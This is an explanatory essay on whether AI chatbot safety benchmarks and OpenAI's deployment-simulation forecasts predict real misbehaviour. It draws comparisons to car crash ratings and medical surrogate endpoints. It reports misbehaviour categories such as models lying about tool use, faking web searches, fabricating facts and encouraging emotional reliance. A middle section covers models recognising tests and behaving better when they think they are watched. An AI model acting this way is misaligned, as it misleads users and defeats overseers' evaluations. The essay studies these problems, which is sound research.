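| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% | 10 | 25.8% | 10 |

Luna drops from second place under the first method to fourth under the second, but less than a point separates those places under the second method. Terra is first and DeepSeek last under both methods. On helpful behaviour, Terra leads Luna by only 0.2 points, and leaving out either of two large benchmarks reverses their order.

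The weights matter more to someone interested in a particular harm. When every conversation counts equally, two of the 26 benchmarks supply 52% of the tests for harmful behaviour, while VERA-MH, the benchmark for suicide risk, supplies 1.4%. Giving every benchmark equal weight raises VERA-MH's share to 4%. With either method, a chatbot could do much worse than other chatbots on VERA-MH and hardly fall in the ranking.

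The benchmarks in ImpactBench mostly rank the ten models alike. For avoiding harmful behaviour, the rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.90, with a median of 0.80. This looks like good convergent validity, but some of the agreement may come from shared method, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues converted all the benchmarks to the same kind of simulated conversation and graded them with the same kind of judge. Campbell and Fiske's test is meant to check for this.

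*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used six models to estimate the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Switching questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats was enough to change scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. If 0.25 is right, the formula for noise from the five-chatbot example implies that the composite's measured correlation with harm would be only half the true correlation, even if deaths were counted perfectly. But the interval is so wide that the composite could be nearly useless or very good.

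### Ranking without a single property

A composite score doesn't have to measure a single property to be useful. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. *Measuring what Matters* allows combining several measures when none is adequate alone. A consumer price index, for example, combines bread prices, rents and bus fares, and is useful because its weights reflect what people spend.

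Deaths linked to chatbots probably have several causes too. One chatbot might encourage a suicidal user, while another might fail to notice the danger. Combining tests for both failures could predict deaths better than either test alone, especially if the tests were uncorrelated, because each would then add information the other lacks. Low agreement between benchmarks is therefore a serious objection to treating them as interchangeable, but a much weaker objection to combining them.

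Choosing the weights is difficult. HELM Safety weights its five benchmarks equally, which would be right for predicting deaths only if all five mattered equally. Researchers could instead choose the weights that best fit the recorded deaths, but this requires many more chatbots than benchmarks. With five benchmarks and five chatbots, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the five death counts exactly, even if the benchmark scores are random numbers.

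## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates before release

Deaths linked to chatbots are too few to show how heavily each safety test should count. Misbehaviour is much more common, and a company can measure it in its own users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. This comparison checks whether tests predict how a model behaves in the product, but not what happens to users as a result.

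### How deployment simulation works

The method, called deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model. For GPT-5.4, it worked like this:

1. The researchers took a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote a new reply in place of the one GPT-5.2 had given.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
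4. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled each reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flagged in each category became the forecast.
5. The researchers froze the forecasts. They later ran the same judge on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the rates.

If the judge flags 10 of 200,000 simulated replies, for example, the forecast is about 5 per 100,000.

Eleven of the categories are types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. Three categories resemble the behaviour at issue in the lawsuits: giving unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs (which OpenAI labels "mental health"), and encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance.

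The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers also forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

Deployment simulation improves on most benchmarks by using prompts that people really write, including messages deep into long conversations. It also uses the same definition of failure for the forecast and the outcome, whereas the test results and real-use figures for Ash used different definitions.

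However, the new model writes only one reply per conversation, and an older model wrote the earlier ones. The method therefore can't show whether a new model would gradually lead someone into a delusion over several weeks. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but such spirals are probably too rare to change an average over ordinary conversations much.

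### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI's usual pre-release test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the eleven types of disallowed content. Williams and colleagues checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a type would become more or less common with a new model.

For deployment simulation, OpenAI compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel. Simulated harassment, for instance, rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The actual rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4, so the simulation got the direction right but greatly underestimated the increase.

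When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. These percentages come from only 13 cases, and much of the gap comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts showed no change between models, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction.

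| Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold (13) | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without extremism (10) | 9 | 7 |
| All changes (27) | 20 | 16 |
| All changes, without extremism (24) | 17 | 16 |

It's reasonable to penalise a ceiling effect like this, but it affects only one set of prompts, and OpenAI could fix it by writing harder ones. The effect is weak evidence that hard prompts are generally worse predictors of real behaviour. In the other eight categories, the two methods did about equally well.

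Even with the ties counted as errors, the result could be luck. In five of the 13 cases, only the simulation was right, and there were no cases where only Challenging Prompts was right. If the methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The 13 cases also aren't independent, since they come from the same nine categories across three releases by one company.

The restriction to large changes also makes the forecasts harder to use, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

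### The correlation of 0.91

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the actual rates directly. Across 60 pairs, from 20 categories and three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is an equal step. This does not show that the forecasts were very accurate, because the categories range from fewer than one flagged reply per 100,000 to hundreds, and pooling common and rare categories produces a high correlation even when the forecasts are poor.

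In this invented example, every forecast is wrong by a factor of two:

| Behaviour | Actual rate per 100,000 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 200 |
| D | 1,000 | 500 |

The base-10 logarithms of the actual rates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the forecasts' are 0.30, 0.70, 2.30 and 2.70, so r is 4.40 / √(5 × 4.16) = 0.96. The correlation is high because D is a thousand times as common as A, and a twofold error is small by comparison. But such forecasts would be little help to a company that would delay a release over a doubling in self-harm replies.

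Someone could get the same numbers without making a real forecast. Suppose the four rates were 2, 5, 200 and 500 with the old model and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with the new one. A person who assumed that nothing would change would also achieve a correlation of 0.96, even though two of the rates halved and the other two doubled.

The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with its actual misbehaviour rates. The rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have almost the same correlation, 0.87. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for both.

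A better test of whether the forecasts add anything is to correlate the changes they implied with the changes that happened. Dividing each forecast and each actual rate by the GPT-5.2 rate, and taking logarithms, gives a correlation of 0.39, with a 95% interval from -0.06 to 0.71. Without the worst forecast, it would be 0.73. The forecasts probably contain some information about changes, but much less than a correlation of 0.91 would imply. Even 0.39 may be a little high, because both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rate, and any error in that rate makes them look more alike.

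The pooled correlation also compares types of misbehaviour rather than chatbots. It shows that ChatGPT invents facts more often than it helps with self-harm, but a parent or regulator choosing between chatbots needs to know which one helps with self-harm more often.

### Comparing the forecasts with no change

Before looking at any GPT-5.4 data from real use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than predictions based on the previous model's rates. The results did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66).

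The rates below, per 100,000 replies, include some of the best and worst forecasts, as well as the three categories closest to the lawsuits:

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
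| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Deployment simulation predicted almost exactly that the rate of lying about tools would triple. But in all three categories closest to the lawsuits, the previous rate was closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became 2.5 times as common, while the simulation had forecast a slight fall.

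The self-harm and mental-health forecasts were close to the old rates and too noisy to distinguish from them. If the self-harm forecast rests on about 200,000 simulated replies, the judge flagged only about 11 of them, which is consistent with a true rate from 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000. The self-harm forecast for GPT-5.2 was 1.3 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 5.0.

The registered test hardly depends on self-harm. It scores each forecast p against the actual rate q with this penalty:

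$$-\left[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the actual rate. Among rare behaviours, a twofold error adds 100 times as much to the penalty if the behaviour is 100 times as common. The researchers averaged the differences in penalty across the 20 categories, so common behaviours largely determined the result. Fabricated facts affected the average about 700 times as much as self-harm did. Without the fabricated facts category, the average would have favoured deployment simulation.

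The researchers calculated the p-value by trying every combination of plus and minus signs for the 20 differences. About 66% of the combinations favoured deployment simulation at least as much as the real results did. Because the result depended heavily on a few categories, the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

Williams and colleagues report that deployment simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because selecting categories that changed at least 1.5-fold guarantees that the previous rate is wrong by at least that factor in each of them.

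### Changes to the forecasts after release

The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the methods they were comparing against. The p-values changed considerably along the way:

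| Version | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they weren't significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues report all three versions and warn against treating the final 0.047 as a confirmed result. Both corrections made their method look worse, which is some reassurance that they didn't pick the analysis that suited them.

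Challenging Prompts was also a rather weak baseline, because it wasn't designed to estimate real rates. The researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. Since a line has two parameters, three points give very little evidence of whether it fits. For help with non-violent crimes, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. A more cautious use of the same prompts, perhaps one that assumed smaller changes, might have produced better forecasts.

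### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors to two sources. One is the environment, for example if the browser in the simulation works differently from the one in ChatGPT. The other is a change in the conversations, since people may use a new model for different things. To separate them, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Any gap between the simulation with GPT-5.4's conversations and real use must come from the environment. Any gap between the two simulations must come from the conversations. The errors multiply:

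$$\text{total error} = \text{environment error} \times \text{conversation error}$$

If the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

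This is encouraging for the method, because a company can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. It's less encouraging for outside testers, because OpenAI got one rate wrong by a factor of 21 even with access to the model, the conversations and the production software.

Tools are especially hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown the simulated and real versions side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

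Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although some of this may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions. The study measured GPT-5.4's rates only from 12 to 26 March, and a forecast that was right in those two weeks could be wrong a month later.

### Models that recognise a test

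A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Recognising tests could also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two chatbots each give bad replies in 10% of real crisis conversations. If one recognises half of a benchmark's conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will fail 5% of the items. The other, which never recognises a test, will fail 10% and look twice as dangerous.

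Deployment simulation should make tests harder for models to recognise because it uses real conversations. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of items from traditional evaluations as tests.

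Those evaluations were coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating. Many have an obvious format, such as an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The comparison included neither Challenging Prompts nor any mental-health benchmark. Challenging Prompts also consists of real conversations, so awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain why it did worse. Mental-health benchmarks may be easier to recognise because their users are simulated, but the study didn't test this.

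Newer models may also recognise simulations built from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which involved several models.

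Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol in this simulation (34 compared with 73), and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test. So the test awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its better behaviour. But Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognise more tests than it mentions. If so, leaving out those tasks doesn't rule out test awareness as an explanation.

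### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

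*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real-world rates. As with the 0.91, this is partly because some categories are more common than others.

They also ranked the five models within each category, which comes much closer to measuring whether a test can distinguish better chatbots from worse ones. The average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories. A result this strong would be very unlikely if WildChat had no relation to real use (p = 0.00002), although a single ranking of five models proves little. This is good evidence that a test built from ordinary conversations can rank one company's models better than chance, but the ranking is far from reliable, and the average doesn't show how well it works for self-harm in particular.

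The errors were much larger for six categories related to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and about two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages. The dataset therefore has few conversations suitable for studying harmful spirals.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. That is strong agreement between tests, but OpenAI can't check whether the rankings match the real misbehaviour rates of other companies' models. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge might favour OpenAI's other models.

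### Later forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, and bad mental-health replies about 40% less often, down from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be a false positive.

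The card gives a median error of 1.2 for an improved version of the simulation. This figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations and comparing the results with its real rates, so it measures the environment error but not the effect of changes in what people ask a new model. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but considered a fair check infeasible because the simulation had changed so much since. The Astra card's section on forecasting covers coding tasks inside OpenAI and doesn't compare any earlier ChatGPT forecast with real rates either.

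Improving the method is sensible, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. OpenAI could get a longer record by continuing to run the old version alongside the new one until the results are in.

### Whose conversations, and whose judge

All the forecasts and outcomes in the study come from OpenAI. The researchers excluded users who had opted out of sharing their data, temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. People discussing suicide may be especially likely to use a temporary chat or refuse to share their data, and the study can't show whether ChatGPT responds differently to those who do. The researchers included only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and did not include GPT-4o, the subject of the best-known lawsuits.

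The same judge model produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so its consistent mistakes appear in both and don't count as forecasting errors. This matters most for rare behaviour, where many of the flagged cases can be false alarms, as with OpenAI's figures on users in crisis. A steady rate of false alarms would be easy to forecast, which would make the method look more accurate than it is.

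OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. It found none in real GPT-5.4 conversations, but Williams and colleagues can rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and only if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The audit could miss a new way of endangering suicidal users, even one almost as common as all the unsafe self-harm replies combined.

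Even accurate forecasts of these rates wouldn't predict injuries. The rate of unsafe self-harm replies fell by about a quarter between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000. But if most of the danger comes from a few replies to people who are about to harm themselves, the overall rate could fall that much without preventing any deaths. The study has no data on what happened to the people who received the replies.

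## How car crash ratings and medical surrogate endpoints were validated

Unlike OpenAI's forecasters, researchers who study car crashes and drug trials often know what happened to the people involved. They have compared crash-test ratings with road deaths, and laboratory measurements with patients' survival. The crash ratings predicted deaths quite well, but one well-known medical measurement improved in patients taking a treatment that increased their risk of death.

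### Side-crash ratings and driver deaths

Since 2003, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has rated how well cars protect people in side crashes. In its test, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Two dummies the size of small women measure the forces on the body, and engineers measure how far the side of the car intrudes into the cabin. The institute then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

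In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Teoh and Lund, two of the institute's own researchers, compared these ratings with real crashes. They grouped cars by model and by the years in which the model's rating stayed the same, such as the 2008–09 Ford Taurus. All 72 groups had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so any link between ratings and deaths could not be explained by whether a car had those airbags.

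The death counts came from a census of fatal crashes on American public roads, which recorded 357 drivers of these cars killed in left-side impacts between 2000 and 2009. Teoh and Lund measured exposure in two ways, using about 53 million years of car registrations and about 267,000 drivers in police-reported left-side crashes, a number estimated from a national sample. For this comparison, they recalculated the ratings without the results from the back-seat dummy.

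| Rating | Driver deaths | Deaths per million registered vehicle-years | Deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 4.4 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.8 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.3 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 17.1 | 347 |

Deaths per registered car depend on both how often a car crashes and how well it protects the driver. Cars with good ratings might also crash less because they have better stability control or more careful owners. Measuring deaths per crash removes most of this influence, and the difference between good and poor cars was almost the same on both measures (75% and 73%). Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what happens during the crash.

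Drivers' fragility and the weight of their cars also affect the risk of death. Drivers over 65 were about twice as likely to die as those aged 30 to 64, and each extra 500 pounds (227 kg) of car weight lowered the odds of death by about 18%. When Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, the estimated reduction in risk from a good rating, compared with a poor one, fell only from 76% to 70%.

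That is a large effect, but only eight of the 72 groups had a poor rating. If those eight differed from the rest in some other way, analysing hundreds of deaths wouldn't reveal it, just as adding benchmark items doesn't make up for having few chatbots.

One result suggests that cars with good side ratings may also have safer drivers. These cars had 57% fewer deaths per registered car in frontal crashes and 65% fewer in rear crashes, which the side test doesn't simulate. Teoh and Lund explain this by saying that a strong cabin helps in every kind of crash, but safer drivers could produce the same pattern. If safer drivers accounted for the whole difference in frontal crashes, and for as much of the difference in side crashes, the car itself would reduce deaths in side crashes by only about 26%. The figures per crash make an effect that small unlikely, but drivers of poor-rated cars could still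 have more severe crashes.

### The ratings that predicted little

Most of the ratings that make up the overall rating added little to the prediction of deaths. When Teoh and Lund put all the driver ratings they were testing into one model, only the rating for the car's structure, based on how far its side intruded, was significantly related to deaths. The torso and pelvis ratings had predicted deaths on their own, but apparently only because a stronger structure also protects the dummy.

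Yet in the institute's scoring system, a car loses 10 points for a poor structure rating and 20 for a poor torso rating. The overall rating predicted deaths even though its weights didn't match how well each part predicted them. This is encouraging for composite chatbot scores, whose weights are also largely a matter of judgment, but nobody could have learned from the crash tests alone which part best predicted deaths.

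The head and neck rating couldn't be expected to predict much, because all but two of the vehicle groups were rated good. The share of tested cars with a good overall rating rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010. Good ratings had also become almost universal in the older frontal test before the institute introduced a harder one in 2012 (Teoh and Monfort, 2023, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*).

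When most cars get a test's top rating, the measurements behind the rating may still be informative. Teoh and Arbelaez (2022), in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, compared these measurements with driver deaths from 2000 to 2016. Mueller, summarising an earlier version of the analysis, reports that lower forces and less intrusion were associated with a lower risk of death, so improvements mattered even when they didn't change a car's rating.

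### Euro NCAP stars and the weight of the car

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives cars stars instead. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked the stars against police reports of crashes between two cars in Sweden from 1994 to early 2000. They had no measure of how violent each crash was, so they used the driver of the other car as a comparison:

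$$R = \frac{\text{both drivers injured} + \text{only this car's driver injured}}{\text{both drivers injured} + \text{only the other driver injured}}$$

An R below 1 means that drivers of the rated car were severely or fatally injured less often than the drivers they collided with. For three-star cars, both drivers were severely or fatally injured in 68 crashes, only the driver of the three-star car in 59, and only the other driver in 140. So R = (68 + 59) / (68 + 140) = 0.61.

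| Stars | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | R | R adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall found that the risk of injury fell with each extra star in a car's crash rating after they adjusted for weight. Before the adjustment, three-star cars appeared safest, but they were also the heaviest, and the heavier car in a collision slows down less abruptly. The researchers estimated that every 100 kg changed the risk of injury by 7%.

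Whether to adjust for a car's weight depends on the question. Buyers benefit from the weight, but a test against a fixed barrier doesn't measure that benefit, so researchers need to adjust for weight to find out whether the test itself predicts injuries. Researchers comparing chatbots face a similar choice about whether to adjust for hours of use.

Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Comparisons between individual star levels are less certain. Lie and Tingvall give a standard deviation of 0.03 for the four-star result, but that result is based on only 59 crashes, so the usual formula for paired data gives about 0.1. Most later research on Euro NCAP has found fewer serious injuries in cars with more stars.

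Star ratings did not predict minor injuries, for which the adjusted R was 1.06, 1.12 and 1.04. Minor injuries include neck injuries that can cause lasting health problems, so a rating that predicts deaths can fail to predict a lot of other harm. A chatbot benchmark that predicted suicides might also fail to predict emotional dependence.

Lie and Tingvall also warn that their result does not prove that the stars predict how safe a particular car model is. Manufacturers that care about safety tend to do well in the test, but a car designed only to do well in it might not protect people on the road. Lie and Tingvall recommend continuing to monitor real crashes involving such cars.

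### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat and killed patients

Many drug trials would take years if researchers waited for patients to die or recover, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol or tumour size. A measurement that stands in for a health outcome in a trial is called a surrogate endpoint.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Their risk of death from heart complications was almost four times as high, according to Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and American regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had shown that they saved lives.

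The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs, the surrogate endpoint, also reduced deaths after a heart attack. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

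After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Moricizine later turned out to increase the risk of death too.

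In the patients CAST studied, drugs that clearly improved a strong predictor of death caused more deaths. The trial doesn't show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions.

### Why a correlation across patients is not enough

Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it if a badly damaged heart causes both. In that case, suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. Even if the beats do cause some deaths, a drug's other effects can outweigh the benefit of suppressing them. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason surrogates fail.

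A surrogate endpoint can correlate perfectly with the outcome and still mislead about a treatment's effect, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a diagram. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk of death is 1% for each extra heartbeat per hour without a drug, and 3% for each with it. If the average patient has 10 extra beats without the drug and 5 with it, the average risk of death is 10% without the drug and 15% with it. The extra beats predict risk perfectly within each group, but the drug increases deaths by half even though it halves the extra beats.

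When a marker combines dangerous and harmless cases, the total can fall while the share of dangerous cases rises. In a trial of finasteride to prevent prostate cancer, fewer men on the drug developed cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were aggressive. A chatbot update could similarly remove many harmless replies that a judge model scores poorly, while the remaining failures became more dangerous.

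A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and deaths from heart disease. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomized trial found that it increased heart problems. Similarly, if harm fell when one company improved its benchmark scores by retraining its model, it might not fall when another company improves its scores by adding a filter.

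Under a strict condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, knowing which treatment a patient received should not help researchers predict the outcome once they know the patient's surrogate measurement. The invented drug fails this test because a patient with five extra beats has a 5% risk without it and a 15% risk with it. A chatbot benchmark would pass only if two chatbots with the same score were equally dangerous for the same users.

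### Comparing effects across many trials

Researchers can check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) developed methods for doing this with data from several trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. In trial-level validation, each randomized trial provides one data point, consisting of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Because patients are assigned to treatment at random, both effects come from the treatment and not from differences between patients.

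Mohr, Kurt and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting overall survival benefit in previously untreated, unresectable or metastatic melanoma*, did this for advanced skin cancer with 24 trials. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. They measured each effect with a hazard ratio (HR), which compares how quickly events happen in two groups. An HR of 0.5 for death means that patients on the new treatment die at half the rate of the others. Giving larger trials more weight, Mohr and colleagues fitted this line:

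$$\ln(\text{HR for death}) = -0.05 + 0.50 \times \ln(\text{HR for progression or death})$$

If a treatment halves the rate of progression or death, the equation predicts a log hazard ratio for death of -0.05 + 0.50 × ln(0.5) = -0.40. That is a hazard ratio of 0.67, or a reduction in the death rate of about a third. The 95% interval for the slope of 0.50 runs from 0.35 to 0.65. The correlation between treatment effects on progression or death and effects on death alone was 0.81 (interval 0.58 to 0.92).

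Mohr and colleagues then left out each trial in turn and predicted its result from the others. The actual result fell inside the 95% prediction interval for 23 of the 24 trials. This doesn't show that the predictions were precise enough to be useful, because a 95% interval should contain about 95% of results however wide it is. In a harder test, the model correctly predicted whether the effect on survival would be statistically significant for 20 of the 24 trials. Its predictions were also within 0.05 of the actual hazard ratio for death in three newer trials.

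The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can confidently predict any benefit for the outcome. In a melanoma trial with 400 patients, the hazard ratio (HR) for progression or death has to be below 0.61 to predict a survival benefit. At 0.61, the predicted HR for death is about 0.74, but the prediction interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1, and an HR of 1 means no benefit. So if a drug reduced the hazard of progression or death by 30%, researchers still couldn't confidently predict that patients would live longer.

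### How strong the correlation has to be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses the benefits of new treatments. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposes that a surrogate is valid if treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome have a correlation of at least 0.85. The lower end of the confidence interval also has to reach 0.85, and the evidence has to be highly reliable. A surrogate is invalid if the correlation is 0.7 or less, and its validity is unclear if the correlation is in between. By this standard, the correlation of 0.81 in melanoma is only moderate.

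The invented example with five chatbots also had a correlation of 0.85, but its interval started at -0.12. By the same method, an interval starting at 0.85 would require an observed correlation of about 0.99 with five data points, 0.95 with about 15, or 0.90 with about 85. The example also correlated scores with incidents, whereas IQWiG requires a correlation between changes in the surrogate and changes in the outcome.

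Drug companies face the same difficulty when they have few trials. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (2025), Buch and Schönstein simulated validations with five trials of 1,000 patients each and a true correlation of 0.85. With hazard ratios of 0.7, the method based on the surrogate threshold effect had about a 40% chance of proving the surrogate valid, and the correlation method did worse. Buch and Schönstein, who work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, suggest that less conservative rules might help.

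*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls IQWiG's cut-offs arbitrary, and IQWiG acknowledges that no cut-off is generally accepted. Few surrogates meet IQWiG's threshold. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* applied IQWiG's criteria to 202 analyses of whether tumour shrinkage predicts survival or slower progression. None scored high, and 85 didn't report enough to be scored.

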